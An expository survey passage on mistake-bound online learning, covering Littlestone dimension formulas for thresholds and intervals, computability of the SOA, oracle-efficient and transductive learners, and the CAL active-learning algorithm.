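*Formal Learning Theory Kernel* (Gupta, 2026) is a formal version of this theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The library contains 354 theorems in 21,728 lines, with no steps left unproved. It defines mistake trees, version spaces and the SOA, and uses the SOA to prove that every class of finite Littlestone dimension has a mistake bound. It also contains a proof that thresholds on the natural numbers are learnable from random examples but have no mistake bound.

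The library's documentation page *Online Learning Characterization Theorems* also lists the equality between the optimal mistake bound and the Littlestone dimension. The formal statement covers both finite and infinite classes but requires $C$ to be nonempty. In the library, a mistake bound is a natural number or infinity, while the Littlestone dimension of an empty class is below zero, so the two can't be equal when $C$ is empty.

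The theorem puts no limit on the time a learner takes to predict, and computing the dimensions that the SOA compares can be very hard.

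## Intervals on a line: the exact number of mistakes

Thresholds and intervals are simple enough that their Littlestone dimension has a formula, so a learner's number of mistakes can be compared with the exact optimum. Littlestone's 1988 paper gives the value for $2^n$ thresholds. The formula for intervals dates from 2026.

### Thresholds

The eight thresholds have VC dimension 1, yet an adversary can force three mistakes by repeatedly presenting the middle point of the remaining range and contradicting the prediction. Littlestone used the same construction for $2^n$ thresholds on the points $1, \dots, 2^n - 1$. The point $2^{n-1}$ splits the class into two threshold classes of half the size, so the adversary can repeat the step and force $n$ mistakes. The halving algorithm never makes more than $n$ mistakes, so the Littlestone dimension is exactly $n$, while the VC dimension is 1 for every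 $n \ge 1$.

For any number $c$ of thresholds, the dimension is $\lfloor \log_2 c \rfloor$. The surviving thresholds always form an unbroken run, and a question splits a run of $s$ thresholds into two shorter runs, the smaller with at most $\lfloor s/2 \rfloor$ members. The adversary does best by splitting as evenly as possible, so it can force at most three mistakes with fifteen thresholds and four with sixteen.

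On the real line, an adversary can force any number of mistakes. For each $a$ between 0 and 1, let $f_a(x) = 1$ if $x < a$ and 0 otherwise. Let $p$ be the largest point labelled 1 so far (0 at the start) and $q$ the smallest point labelled 0 (1 at the start). The adversary presents the midpoint $(p+q)/2$ and gives it the label the learner did not predict, which halves the gap between $p$ and $q$ but never closes it. The threshold $f_q$ always survives, because every point labelled 1 lies below $q$ and every point labelled 0 lies at or above it. The Littlestone dimension is therefore infinite. Sutherland and Hu prove this with the same midpoint adversary, and *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) writes out the mistake tree, whose nodes are fractions with powers of two as denominators. If the instances are only the multiples of $2^{-n}$ strictly between 0 and 1, the dimension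 is $n$, so each extra binary digit of precision allows one more mistake.

If this game goes on forever, there may be no threshold that fits all the labels. For example, if the learner predicts 0 at $1/2$ and 1 from then on, the adversary labels $1/2$ with 1 and then $3/4, 5/8, 9/16, \dots$ with 0. The threshold $a$ would then have to be greater than $1/2$ but no greater than $1/2 + 2^{-n}$ for any $n$, which is impossible. The adversary can avoid this by choosing, after each label, a closed interval strictly inside the remaining gap and presenting its midpoint next. These nested closed intervals have a point in common, and the threshold at that point fits the whole sequence. So for any deterministic learner, there is a fixed target and a sequence of points on which the learner makes infinitely many mistakes.

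A class can have infinite VC dimension and still let a learner make only finitely many mistakes on every realizable sequence. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) gives the example of non-decreasing functions on a grid of natural numbers. In two dimensions, these functions can label the points $(0,n), (1,n-1), \dots, (n,0)$ in every possible way, because none of these points is at least as large as another in both coordinates. This is true for every $n$, so no single mistake bound covers all realizable sequences. But the class has no infinite mistake tree, so a learner can keep its mistakes finite on each one.

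### The version space of an interval

An interval concept on the points $1, \dots, m$ labels every point from $a$ to $b$ with 1 and all others with 0. The class also contains the empty interval, which labels everything 0, so it has $1 + m(m+1)/2$ concepts, or 37 when $m = 8$.

Until an example has label 1, the examples divide the line into blocks of unlabelled points. The concepts that remain possible are the empty interval and every interval that fits inside one block. On eight points, the example $(4, 0)$ leaves the blocks $\{1,2,3\}$ and $\{5,6,7,8\}$, which contain 6 and 10 nonempty intervals. With the empty interval, 17 concepts remain.

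If 4 has label 1 instead, the left end is 1, 2, 3 or 4 and the right end is 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8, which leaves $4 \cdot 5 = 20$ intervals. The labels of points below 4 now depend only on the left end, and the labels of points above 4 only on the right end. The learner therefore faces two separate threshold problems, one with four candidates and one with five. Their dimensions add to $2 + 2 = 4$, because an adversary can force mistakes in one problem and then the other, and a learner can use a separate optimal strategy for each.

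Learning an interval thus looks like two binary searches, which suggests about $2 \log_2 m$ mistakes. Chen and Maass (1992), in *On-Line Learning of Rectangles*, built a learner for $d$-dimensional boxes from $2d$ such searches, one for each side. They had to make the searches tolerate errors, because a wrong prediction may not reveal which search caused it. On a line, the first positive example removes this difficulty, since each new point lies to its left or right and so tests only the endpoint on that side.

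Earlier work had determined only the order of growth. For unions of $j$ intervals on $T$ points, *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (2025) bounded the optimal number of mistakes by a constant times $j \log T$.

### A game of cutting rods

To find the exact number, Daga and Ramu turn the adversary's problem into a game. A block of $g$ unlabelled points becomes a rod of length $g + 1$. Presenting the $i$-th point of the block cuts the rod into pieces of length $u = i$ and $v = g + 1 - i$. If the label is 0, these pieces represent the two smaller blocks. If the label is 1, two threshold problems remain, with $u$ and $v$ candidates, and the adversary can force

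$$\lfloor \log_2 u \rfloor + \lfloor \log_2 v \rfloor$$

more mistakes. This number is the value of the cut.

The adversary can force $d$ mistakes exactly when it can make $d$ cuts in a row with values at least $d-1, d-2, \dots, 0$. Each time the learner predicts 1, the adversary answers 0, which forces a mistake, and makes the next cut. If the learner predicts 0 at the $i$-th cut, the adversary answers 1. It has then forced $i$ mistakes, and it can force the other $d - i$ because the cut has value at least $d - i$.

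For eight points the rod has length 9. To force four mistakes, the adversary needs four successive cuts with values of at least 3, 2, 1 and 0. It can cut 9 into 4 and 5 (value 4), then 4 into 2 and 2 (value 2), then 5 into 2 and 3 (value 2), and finally any piece of length 2 into 1 and 1 (value 0). For example, it can make these cuts by presenting points 4, 2, 6 and 1 while the learner keeps predicting 1.

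Five mistakes would require a first cut of value at least 4, and the only such cut of a rod of length 9 splits it into 4 and 5. The second cut would then need value 3, but no cut of a piece of length 4 or 5 has value above 2. The optimum for eight points is therefore four mistakes, although counting concepts gives a bound of $\lfloor \log_2 37 \rfloor = 5$.

The general result is

$$\mathrm{Ldim}(\mathrm{Int}_m) = \max\{d : P(d) \le m + 1\},$$

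where $\mathrm{Int}_m$ is the class of intervals on $m$ points and $P(0), P(1), P(2), \dots$ is the sequence 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 14, 20, and so on. From 10 onward, each term is twice the term two places before it. $P(d)$ is the length of the shortest rod on which the adversary can force $d$ mistakes.

The numbers 5 and 7 come from the first three cuts. The shortest rod with a cut of value $r$ has length

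$$c(r) = 2^{\lfloor r/2 \rfloor} + 2^{\lceil r/2 \rceil},$$

which gives 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 for $r = 0, \dots, 5$. Suppose $d \ge 3$ and the adversary makes its second and third cuts in different pieces of the original rod. Those pieces must have lengths of at least $c(d-2)$ and $c(d-3)$, so the rod has length at least $c(d-2) + c(d-3)$, which equals $P(d)$. For five mistakes this is $6 + 4 = 10$. If the third cut is inside part of the piece cut second, a case analysis gives the same bound. Daga and Ramu also construct a full sequence of cuts for a rod of length $P(d)$, so the bound is exact.

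The estimate of two binary searches therefore gives the correct growth rate but is slightly too high. For $m \ge 3$, the dimension is $2 \log_2(m+1)$ minus an amount that oscillates between about 1.61 and 2.65.

### Why waiting for a positive example can cost a mistake

A natural learner predicts 0 until it sees a label 1, then uses binary search to find each endpoint. On seven points the optimum is four mistakes, since $P(4) = 7 \le 8 < P(5) = 10$, but this learner can make five. In the game below, it predicts 0 whenever the remaining candidates are evenly split.

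| Point | Prediction | True label | Possible left ends afterwards | Possible right ends afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1, 2 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6, 7 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

The last four predictions are ties, and an adversary could contradict either choice. Only the first mistake is avoidable. At point 4, label 1 leaves 16 intervals, on which the adversary can force four more mistakes. Label 0 leaves 13, and since $13 < 2^4$, an optimal learner makes at most three more. An optimal learner therefore predicts 1 at point 4 and makes at most four mistakes in either case. It has to guess that this unseen point is in the interval before it has any evidence that the interval is nonempty.

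Majority vote also predicts 1 here, by 16 votes to 13, and it is optimal for seven points because $\lfloor \log_2 29 \rfloor = 4$. But Daga and Ramu found that the counting bound exceeds the optimum by one for 62,063 of the sizes below 100,000, starting with $m = 5$.

The natural learner can be forced into $d$ mistakes as soon as $m + 1 \ge c(d-1)$, while an optimal learner can be forced into $d$ only when $m + 1 \ge P(d)$. The smallest sizes are:

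| Mistakes | Smallest $m$ for the natural learner | Smallest $m$ for an optimal learner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 6 | 11 | 13 |
| 7 | 15 | 19 |
| 8 | 23 | 27 |

For sizes from the first in a row up to just before the second, the natural learner makes one more mistake in the worst case than the optimum. This happens for 50,847 of the sizes below 100,000. The difference is never more than one, because the learner makes at most one mistake up to and including the first positive example, and its two binary searches are optimal for the intervals that remain. Those intervals are a subset of the original class, so the optimal worst case for them is no higher than for the whole class.

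### An optimal learner and its average

The proof of the upper bound also gives an optimal learner. On a long line, the learner groups neighbouring points into pairs. It predicts the first point it sees from each pair as if the pair were one point on a line half as long, and later copies that point's label to its partner. The copied label is wrong only if the interval begins or ends between the two points, which can happen at most twice. Doubling the length of the line therefore adds at most two mistakes. The learner repeats the pairing until the line is short, then uses a rule based on the lengths of the blocks. Each prediction takes on the order of $\log m$ time.

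Daga and Ramu compared this learner with the natural one on random data. They drew the target uniformly from all intervals on $m$ points, including the empty one, and presented the points in random order.

| $m$ | Worst case, optimal learner | Worst case, natural learner | Average, optimal learner | Average, natural learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 | 7 | 3.12 | 2.67 |
| 63 | 10 | 11 | 5.07 | 3.99 |
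| 255 | 14 | 15 | 7.07 | 5.36 |
| 1,023 | 18 | 19 | 9.01 | 6.79 |
| 4,095 | 22 | 23 | 10.96 | 8.04 |

The optimal learner makes more mistakes on average at every size. A worst-case bound depends only on the hardest combination of target and order, and random data may rarely come close to it. In 300 trials with 4,095 points, the natural learner never made more than 12 mistakes, although its worst case is 23. For data like these, avoiding one mistake in the worst case is a poor reason to accept about three more on average. If an adversary chooses the points, however, a low average on random data does not limit the number of mistakes.

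The experiment tests one optimal learner, and others may do better on average. Daga and Ramu leave open whether, for every $m$, some learner can reach the optimal worst case and also match the natural learner's average on random data.

### Several intervals

The same methods give the exact dimension for unions of at most $j$ intervals. On eight points the results are:

| Intervals allowed | Concepts | Counting bound | Littlestone dimension |
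|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 163 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 247 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 256 | 8 | 8 |

Four intervals can produce any labelling of eight points, so the adversary can force a mistake on every point. More generally, when $m \le 2j$, the class contains every labelling and the dimension is $m$. On somewhat longer lines, each further mistake takes two more points. Once $m + 1$ is at least $4j + 1$, doubling $m + 1$ adds exactly $2j$ mistakes, one for each endpoint. With two intervals, for example, the dimension is 6 on 8 points and 10 on 17 points.

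This growth depends on the adversary choosing the order. Devulapalli and Hanneke showed that a self-directed learner, which chooses the order itself, can learn unions of $j$ intervals with at most $2j$ mistakes, however many points there are. For boxes in $d \geq 2$ dimensions with an adversarial order, the optimal number of mistakes on a grid with $n$ points along each side is on the order of $d \log n$, but the exact number is still open.

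### Learners that toss coins

Randomisation roughly halves the number of mistakes. Daga and Ramu calculated the optimal expected number for thresholds, using the result of Filmus and colleagues on random paths through mistake trees. When $c$ is a power of two, it is $\tfrac12 \log_2 c$, so for the eight thresholds it is 1.5 instead of 3. Between consecutive powers of two, it is linear in $c$.

For intervals on $m$ points, the proven upper and lower bounds on a randomised learner's best expected number of mistakes differ by less than 0.64. Both are close to $\log_2(m+1)$, about half the deterministic optimum. With 4,095 points, the best expected number of mistakes is between 11.37 and 12, compared with 22 for a deterministic learner. The upper bound comes from a version of the natural learner that still waits for a positive example but then uses randomised searches to find the endpoints. Daga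 and Ramu conjecture that the lower bound is exact, and confirmed this by computation for every $m$ up to 70. For seven points, the exact value is $303/128$, about 2.37.

### What the Lean proof covers

Daga and Ramu also proved in Lean the formula for intervals for every $m$ and the formula for unions for every $j$ and $m$. They define the Littlestone dimension by splitting the class at an instance, and prove that this definition agrees with the one by mistake trees. The formal proof covers only the dimension. It does not include the explicit learner, the results on randomised learners, or the theorem that the dimension equals the optimal mistake bound, which Gupta's Lean library proves for general classes. The counts of 50,847 and 62,063 sizes come from exact computation.

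## Learners that see only one consistent concept at a time

The halving algorithm and the SOA both use the whole version space to predict a label. A learner may instead have only a procedure that takes labelled examples and returns one concept that fits them. It can predict with that concept until it makes a mistake, then run the procedure again to get another.

Suppose the procedure always returns the consistent $f_j$ with the smallest $j$ from the eight thresholds. The points 1 to 7 arrive in increasing order, each with label 1. The learner starts with $f_1$, which wrongly labels 1 as 0. It then gets $f_2$, which wrongly labels 2 as 0, and so on, for seven mistakes in all. Majority vote makes one mistake on this sequence, if ties go to 0, and at most three on any sequence.

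A learner that always predicts with a consistent concept makes at most $|C| - 1$ mistakes, because each mistake rules out the concept the learner used and the target is never ruled out. Here that limit is also seven.

The thresholds reach this bound because of which concepts the procedure returns. If it always returned the middle remaining threshold, each mistake would rule out at least half of the remaining thresholds, and the learner would make at most three mistakes.

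For some classes, the learner can make many mistakes no matter how it chooses a consistent concept. Take $N$ functions, each equal to 1 at a different single point and 0 elsewhere. Whichever function $g_x$ the learner uses, the adversary can present $x$ with label 0, which removes only $g_x$. The learner can therefore make $N - 1$ mistakes, even though the class has Littlestone dimension 1.

The learner makes fewer mistakes if it remembers the concepts it has discarded. After two mistakes with label 0, it has received three different functions, and their majority vote is 0 at every point. It can then make a mistake only at the target's own point, and that mistake leaves the target as the only consistent concept. The learner therefore makes at most three mistakes, however large $N$ is, even though two of the three functions in the vote were already known to be wrong.

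### Why the SOA is hard to run

The SOA has the best possible mistake bound, but to predict the label of $x$ it needs the Littlestone dimensions of $V_{x,0}$ and $V_{x,1}$. For a finite class written out as a table, a program can compute them by recursion. It tests whether $V$ has dimension at least $k$ by looking for an instance $x$ at which both $V_{x,0}$ and $V_{x,1}$ have dimension at least $k - 1$. The recursion is at most $\log_2 |C|$ levels deep, so it needs up to about $(2|X|)^{\log_2 |C|}$ tests, which grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table but much more slowly than an exponential. With 1,000 instances and 1,000 concepts, it can take $2000^9$ tests, or about $5 \times 10^{29}$.

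The evidence against a much faster method depends on unproved assumptions. Daga and Ramu list two results of this kind. In *Optimal mistake bound learning is hard* (1998), Frances and Litman reduced computing the VC dimension to computing the Littlestone dimension, which makes the latter LOGNP-hard. LOGNP is a class of problems whose solutions are short enough for a computer to try them all in roughly the time above. The reduction needs no assumption, but it rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for the Littlestone dimension only if some problem in LOGNP has none.

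Manurangsi and Rubinstein (2017), in *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension*, showed that the dimension is hard even to approximate if the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) holds. The original hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula has a satisfying assignment. It states that there is a constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes time $2^{cn}$ (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). The randomised version extends this to algorithms that make random choices.

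The hypothesis turned out to be false. In October 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm found by an AI model that takes time

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

apart from a polynomial factor. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it too. Both algorithms are deterministic, so they also refute the randomised version, since an algorithm that tosses no coins is a special case of one that may.

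Manurangsi and Rubinstein's theorem is still true as an implication, but its premise is false, so it no longer gives any reason to think that the Littlestone dimension is hard to approximate. That doesn't make the dimension easy to compute. In practice little has changed, because OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, according to Szeider in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

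Frances and Litman's reduction holds, but the status of another bound is less clear. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2023) write in *Simple online learning with consistent oracle* that, under "standard cryptographic assumptions", no algorithm computes the dimension from a table of size $n$ in time $n^{o(\log n)}$, but they do not name the assumptions.

### A class with no computable SOA

In *On computable online learning*, Hasrati and Ben-David (2023) proved, without such an assumption, that some classes have finite Littlestone dimension but no computable SOA. A computer can list all the concepts in these classes by printing a program for each one in turn.

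A small example, simpler than a general theory requires, shows how this can happen. Number all computer programs that take no input, and give program $i$ three instances of its own, $t_i$, $a_i$ and $b_i$. The class contains the following concepts for every $i$, each of which is 0 at all other instances:

| Concept | $t_i$ | $a_i$ | $b_i$ | When it is in the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_i$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | always |
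| $v_i$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | always |
| $u'_i$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | if program $i$ halts with output 0 |
| $v'_i$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | if program $i$ halts with output 1 |

A computer can list this class by running all the programs in parallel and adding $u'_i$ or $v'_i$ if program $i$ halts with the right output. The class has Littlestone dimension at most 2, because a learner can guarantee at most two mistakes. It predicts 0 until it sees a label 1, which reveals $i$ and leaves at most three concepts. Three concepts have Littlestone dimension at most 1, so an optimal learner makes at most one more mistake.

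After the example $(t_i, 1)$, only the concepts for program $i$ remain. If the program outputs 1, label 1 at $a_i$ leaves two concepts and label 0 leaves one, so the SOA must predict 1. If the program outputs 0, the SOA must predict 0.

Suppose some program could compute all of these predictions. Then another program could take its own number, compute the SOA's prediction for it, and output the opposite. If the prediction is 0, the program outputs 1, so the SOA should have predicted 1. If the prediction is 1, the same contradiction arises with the labels swapped. So no program can compute all of the SOA's predictions, however the SOA breaks ties.

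Finding one consistent concept is much easier. Kozachinskiy and Steifer note that a computer can go through the list of concepts until it reaches one that fits all the labels so far. Realizability guarantees that the search ends. In the example, a learner can predict 0 until it sees a label 1 and then use any consistent concept. This learner makes at most three mistakes, one more than the upper bound for the uncomputable SOA.

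### What a learner may ask

An oracle is a procedure that the learner can use without seeing how it works. Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2025), in *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls in Online and Transductive Online Learning*, compare several oracles. Three of them are:

| Oracle | Queries allowed | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted consistency oracle | Examples already seen | One concept that fits them |
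| Consistency oracle | Any labelled set | One concept that fits it, or "not realizable" |
| Yes-or-no oracle | Any labelled set | Whether any concept fits it |

Attias and colleagues call the first two oracles "ERM oracles", after "empirical risk minimization", which means choosing a concept with the fewest errors on the data. They also consider a stronger oracle that returns such a concept even if the data is unrealizable.

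For the thresholds and the set $(4,1), (6,0)$, a consistency oracle returns $f_5$ or $f_6$, and the learner cannot control which. The yes-or-no oracle reveals only that the version space is nonempty. The learner can still check whether the data determine the label of a new instance $x$, as in Hirsh's test for new days in EnjoySport, by adding $(x,0)$ to the set in one query and $(x,1)$ in another.

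The yes-or-no oracle can also replace the restricted consistency oracle for any deterministic learner that evaluates concepts only at instances it has already seen. The learner builds each concept one instance at a time, labelling each new instance 0 if the resulting labels are realizable and 1 otherwise. Over $T$ rounds, this multiplies the number of queries by at most about $T$ and leaves the number of mistakes unchanged.

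In all these models, the learner knows only that the class belongs to some family, such as all classes of Littlestone dimension $d$.

### Voting with old concepts

In *Online learning and solving infinite games with an ERM oracle* (2023), Assos, Attias and colleagues showed that a restricted consistency oracle is enough for a mistake bound of $C^d$, for an unspecified constant $C$. Their learner takes a weighted vote of the concepts it has received and updates the weights every round. Kozachinskiy and Steifer replaced the weighted vote with an ordinary majority vote and proved a bound of order $256^d$.

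Their learner keeps a list of concepts from the oracle. At some stages it predicts with only the newest one. If this prediction is wrong, the oracle returns a concept that also fits the new example, and the learner adds it to the list.

At other stages, the learner predicts by majority vote over a block of the most recent concepts. If the majority is wrong at $x$, the learner keeps half of the block, choosing only concepts that were wrong at $x$, and deletes the other half. It keeps wrong concepts because every concept the oracle returns from then on is right at $x$, so $x$ separates the old group from all later ones. If the old group and a later group each have Littlestone dimension at least $m$, their union has dimension at least $m + 1$, because $x$ can be the root of a mistake tree with one group on each side.

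Deleting concepts could undo this progress, so the proof relies on a property that survives deletion. Call a finite set $B$ of concepts $\gamma$-advanced if every nonempty subset $A$ of $B$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{Ldim}(A) \ge \gamma + \log_{16} \frac{|A|}{|B|}.$$

Taking $A = B$ shows that $B$ itself has dimension at least $\gamma$. Keeping only half of the concepts lowers this bound by at most $\log_{16} 2 = 1/4$. Any 16 different concepts form a 1-advanced set, because a single concept has dimension 0 and a set of two or more has dimension at least 1.

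The learner repeats the construction 16 times at each level. It combines the halves it keeps from 16 sets into one set with $\gamma$ larger by $1/2$, so raising the dimension by 1 takes about $16^2 = 256$ times as many mistakes. If the learner made

$$16 + 16^2 + \cdots + 16^{2d}$$

mistakes, it would have a $(d + \tfrac12)$-advanced set of concepts from the class. This is impossible, because the class has dimension only $d$.

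For the eight thresholds, $d = 3$ and this number is 17,895,696, so the bound is useless compared with the simplest learner's seven mistakes. But the bound doesn't depend on the number of concepts, so it also covers infinite classes. Each prediction takes time proportional to the number of mistakes so far, provided the learner can evaluate a concept in constant time. The algorithm doesn't need to know $d$.

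The vote may be a function outside the class. Assos and colleagues' method has a randomised version that predicts with members of the class and has a bound on its expected number of mistakes. Kozachinskiy and Steifer leave open whether their method has such a version.

### Why the cost is exponential

Kozachinskiy and Steifer also give a simple adversary that forces $2^{d+1} - 1$ mistakes. It presents that many different instances and contradicts every prediction. After each mistake, it returns any function that fits the labels so far. These functions can serve as the class, since a set of at most $2^{d+1} - 1$ concepts has Littlestone dimension at most $d$. The last function fits every label, so it can be the target. With a more careful choice of functions, the adversary can force $3^d$ mistakes. For $d = 3$, these bounds are 15 and 27 mistakes, while the SOA makes at most three if it knows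 the class. The best possible base for the exponential bound lies between 3 and 256.

In that game, the learner can ask only about examples it has already seen. Attias and colleagues let the learner make random choices and submit any finite number of labelled sets to an oracle that always returns a concept with the fewest errors. They proved that, for some class of dimension $d$, the learner still makes at least on the order of $2^d$ mistakes on average.

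Their adversary uses $T = 2^d$ instances, each a list of $T - 1$ numbers between 0 and 1. It draws secret random numbers $z_1, \dots, z_{T-1}$ and presents

$$x_1 = (0, 0, \dots, 0), \quad x_2 = (z_1, 0, \dots, 0), \quad x_3 = (z_1, z_2, 0, \dots, 0),$$

and so on. The concepts are thresholds on these instances in a secret order. For each instance, the adversary tosses a coin to choose both the label and the end of the order where the instance goes, relative to all later ones. Some threshold therefore fits all the labels, whatever the coins show.

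Every other list of numbers is equivalent to one of the $x_t$ and has the same label. A list is equivalent to $x_t$ if it agrees with the first $t - 1$ secret numbers but not with the next one. Before $x_{t+1}$ arrives, the learner has not seen $z_t$, and it has probability zero of guessing a random real number exactly in finitely many tries. Its queries therefore almost surely involve no instance equivalent to a later one in the sequence. The oracle can answer them with concepts that give the current instance and all later ones the same label, so the learner gets no information about the next coin toss.

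The learner is wrong with probability $1/2$ in each round, so it makes $2^{d-1}$ mistakes in expectation. With $d = 10$, this is 512 mistakes, while a learner that knows the class can guarantee making at most 10. Both lower bounds hold however long the learner computes, so neither relies on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH).

### Knowing the instances in advance

The adversary is protected by the secret numbers only because the learner can't ask about future instances. In transductive online learning, the learner knows all $T$ instances from the start, so it can find every labelling the class allows on them using only the yes-or-no oracle.

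The learner builds a tree of labellings, with one level for each instance. Starting from the empty labelling, it takes each realizable labelling of the first $i$ instances and queries whether it remains realizable when instance $i + 1$ is labelled 0, and then when it is labelled 1. If the class has VC dimension $d_{\mathrm{VC}}$, the Sauer–Shelah bound limits the number of realizable labellings at every level to order $T^{d_{\mathrm{VC}}}$, so the total number of queries over $T$ levels is of order $T^{d_{\mathrm{VC}}+1}$.

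For thresholds, there are $i + 1$ realizable labellings of the first $i$ points, so the learner needs

$$2(1 + 2 + \cdots + T) = T(T+1)$$

queries. This is 56 for the points 1 to 7, and 10,100 for 100 points, which have $2^{100}$ conceivable labellings.

After this preparation, the learner can predict as if it had known the class all along, so it recovers the optimal mistake bound for the sequence. If Littlestone dimensions are too hard to compute, it can take a majority vote of the labellings instead.

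Some classes need fewer queries. If the learner knows that the concepts are thresholds but does not know the order of the instances, it can find out whether $x$ comes before $y$ with a single query about $(x,1), (y,0)$. It can therefore sort the instances with about $T \log T$ queries and then predict with about $\log_2 T$ mistakes.

With a consistency oracle, randomization reduces the number of queries to order $\log T$. The learner picks two undecided instances at random and asks the oracle for a threshold that separates them. It predicts with this threshold until it makes a mistake. With constant probability, the threshold has at least a third of the undecided instances on each side, so the mistake determines the labels of at least a third of them.

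The learner still needs queries. Attias and colleagues proved that for $T \ge 100$, a learner that uses at most $T/20$ yes-or-no queries makes at least $T/20$ mistakes in expectation, even for thresholds in an unknown order. If $T \ge 2^{d+1}$, a deterministic learner that uses fewer than $T/2$ queries to a consistency oracle can be forced to make at least $2^d - 1$ mistakes on some class of Littlestone dimension $d$.

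### When polynomially many queries are not enough

The number $T^{d_{\mathrm{VC}}+1}$ is polynomial in $T$ only if the VC dimension stays fixed. Wu (2026) studied larger classes in *The Complexity of Oracle-Efficient Realizable Transductive Learning*. If the class allows $N$ labellings of the $T$ instances, the halving algorithm makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes, and Wu asked whether a learner can come close to this bound with polynomially many oracle queries.

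In general it can't. For every fixed $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and $N = 2^{\lfloor T^\beta \rfloor}$, any randomised learner limited to polynomially many queries makes at least on the order of

$$\sqrt{T \log N}$$

mistakes on average for some class and target. With $\beta = 1/2$, this is of order $T^{3/4}$, compared with $T^{1/2}$ for halving. The oracle in this result is stronger than a consistency oracle. The learner may attach any weights to the instances, and the oracle returns a labelling with the highest weighted score. The learner can also compute without limit between queries, so the result does not depend on the ETH or any other hardness assumption.

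Random playout, a 2011 method by Cesa-Bianchi and Shamir, achieves the same rate with two queries per round. They designed it for labels that need not fit any concept, where it bounds how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best concept. So for these classes, realizability does not improve the best worst-case rate for a learner limited to polynomially many queries.

Wu's proof combines small prediction problems into a larger one. The simplest version has $B$ problems, each with $B^2$ labels chosen by fair coin tosses. The class contains the labellings for a new problem only when they are combined with the correct labels for the earlier ones. It also contains a fixed collection of other labellings, large enough that one of them almost always scores higher on a query the learner makes too early. The oracle then returns that labelling, which gives the learner no information about the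 new problem.

The learner therefore makes about $B^2/2$ mistakes on each problem, for a total of about $B^3/2$. The combined sequence has length of order $B^4$, and $\log_2 N$ is only of order $B^2$. Repeating the construction covers the other values of $\beta$. It also gives much smaller classes, with $\log N$ of order $(\log T)^2$, on which the learner's mistakes still grow faster than any power of $\log T$.

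This does not contradict the method that finds all labellings, because Wu's classes have VC dimension of order $T^\beta$ and that method would need far more than polynomially many queries on them. If $N$ is polynomial in $T$, the learner can find the whole class with at most $2TN$ queries and then use halving.

Attias and colleagues asked whether a randomised learner can make on the order of $d_{\mathrm{VC}} \log T$ mistakes with at most $T^a \cdot 2^{O(d_{\mathrm{VC}})}$ queries, where $a$ is the same for every class. Wu showed that a number of queries polynomial in $T$ alone is not enough. But on Wu's classes, $2^{O(d_{\mathrm{VC}})}$ can be exponentially larger than any polynomial in $T$, so Attias and colleagues' question remains open.

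## Boxes: asking for a label only where consistent concepts disagree

In the last section, the learner queried an oracle for information about the class and received labels without requesting them. In active learning, the learner knows the class but must request the labels. It usually starts with a pool of $n$ unlabelled instances, all of which it can see. It requests one label at a time and can use each answer to choose the next instance. It makes no predictions along the way, so there are no mistakes to count. The aim is to find the correct label of every instance in the pool with as few requests as possible.

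### The CAL algorithm

In speech recognition, recordings are plentiful but labelling them is laborious. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, had such problems in mind when they described a method now known by their initials, CAL. The idea had already appeared in the conference paper *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling*. On a pool, CAL works as follows:

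1. Put the instances in random order and let $V = C$.
2. Take the next instance $x$. If all concepts in $V$ give it the same label, record that label without a request.
3. Otherwise, $x$ is in the region of disagreement. Request its label and remove from $V$ every concept that gives a different one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every instance has a label.

*If the target is in the class and the answers are correct, every label that CAL infers is correct.* Correct answers never remove the target from $V$, so if all concepts in $V$ agree on $x$, the target agrees with them. $\square$

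Jamieson (2010) makes the same argument in *Realizable Active Learning Notes*. The labels that CAL skips would remove no concepts, so CAL ends with the same version space as a learner that requests all $n$ labels.

The proof fails if the target is outside the class. Suppose the target labels 5 with 1 and every other point with 0, and CAL uses the eight thresholds. If it requests the label of 4 first, only $f_1, \dots, f_4$ remain. They all label 5 with 0, so CAL records that wrong label without requesting the true one.

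CAL doesn't need to list the version space. Dasgupta explains in *Two faces of active learning* that it can keep the labelled examples and test each new instance with two queries to a consistency oracle, one for each label. If both labels are possible, CAL requests the true one.

For neural networks, even this was impractical, so Cohn and colleagues trained two networks to imitate Mitchell's boundaries $S$ and $G$. One labelled as few points as possible with 1, the other labelled as many as possible with 1, and the learner requested labels where the two disagreed. They tested this method on predicting whether a power system was secure. Training on 500 random examples and then 300 selected ones gave an error of 5.17%, compared with 5.47% for 800 random examples. With 2,000 selected examples instead of 300, the error was 4.21%, compared with 4.82% for the same number of random ones.

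### Thresholds in random order

There are $n + 1$ thresholds on $n$ points. Since $r$ answers can distinguish at most $2^r$ concepts, a learner needs at least $\log_2(n+1)$ requests in the worst case. Binary search, which always requests the label of the middle point in the region of disagreement, needs at most $\lceil \log_2(n+1) \rceil$ requests.

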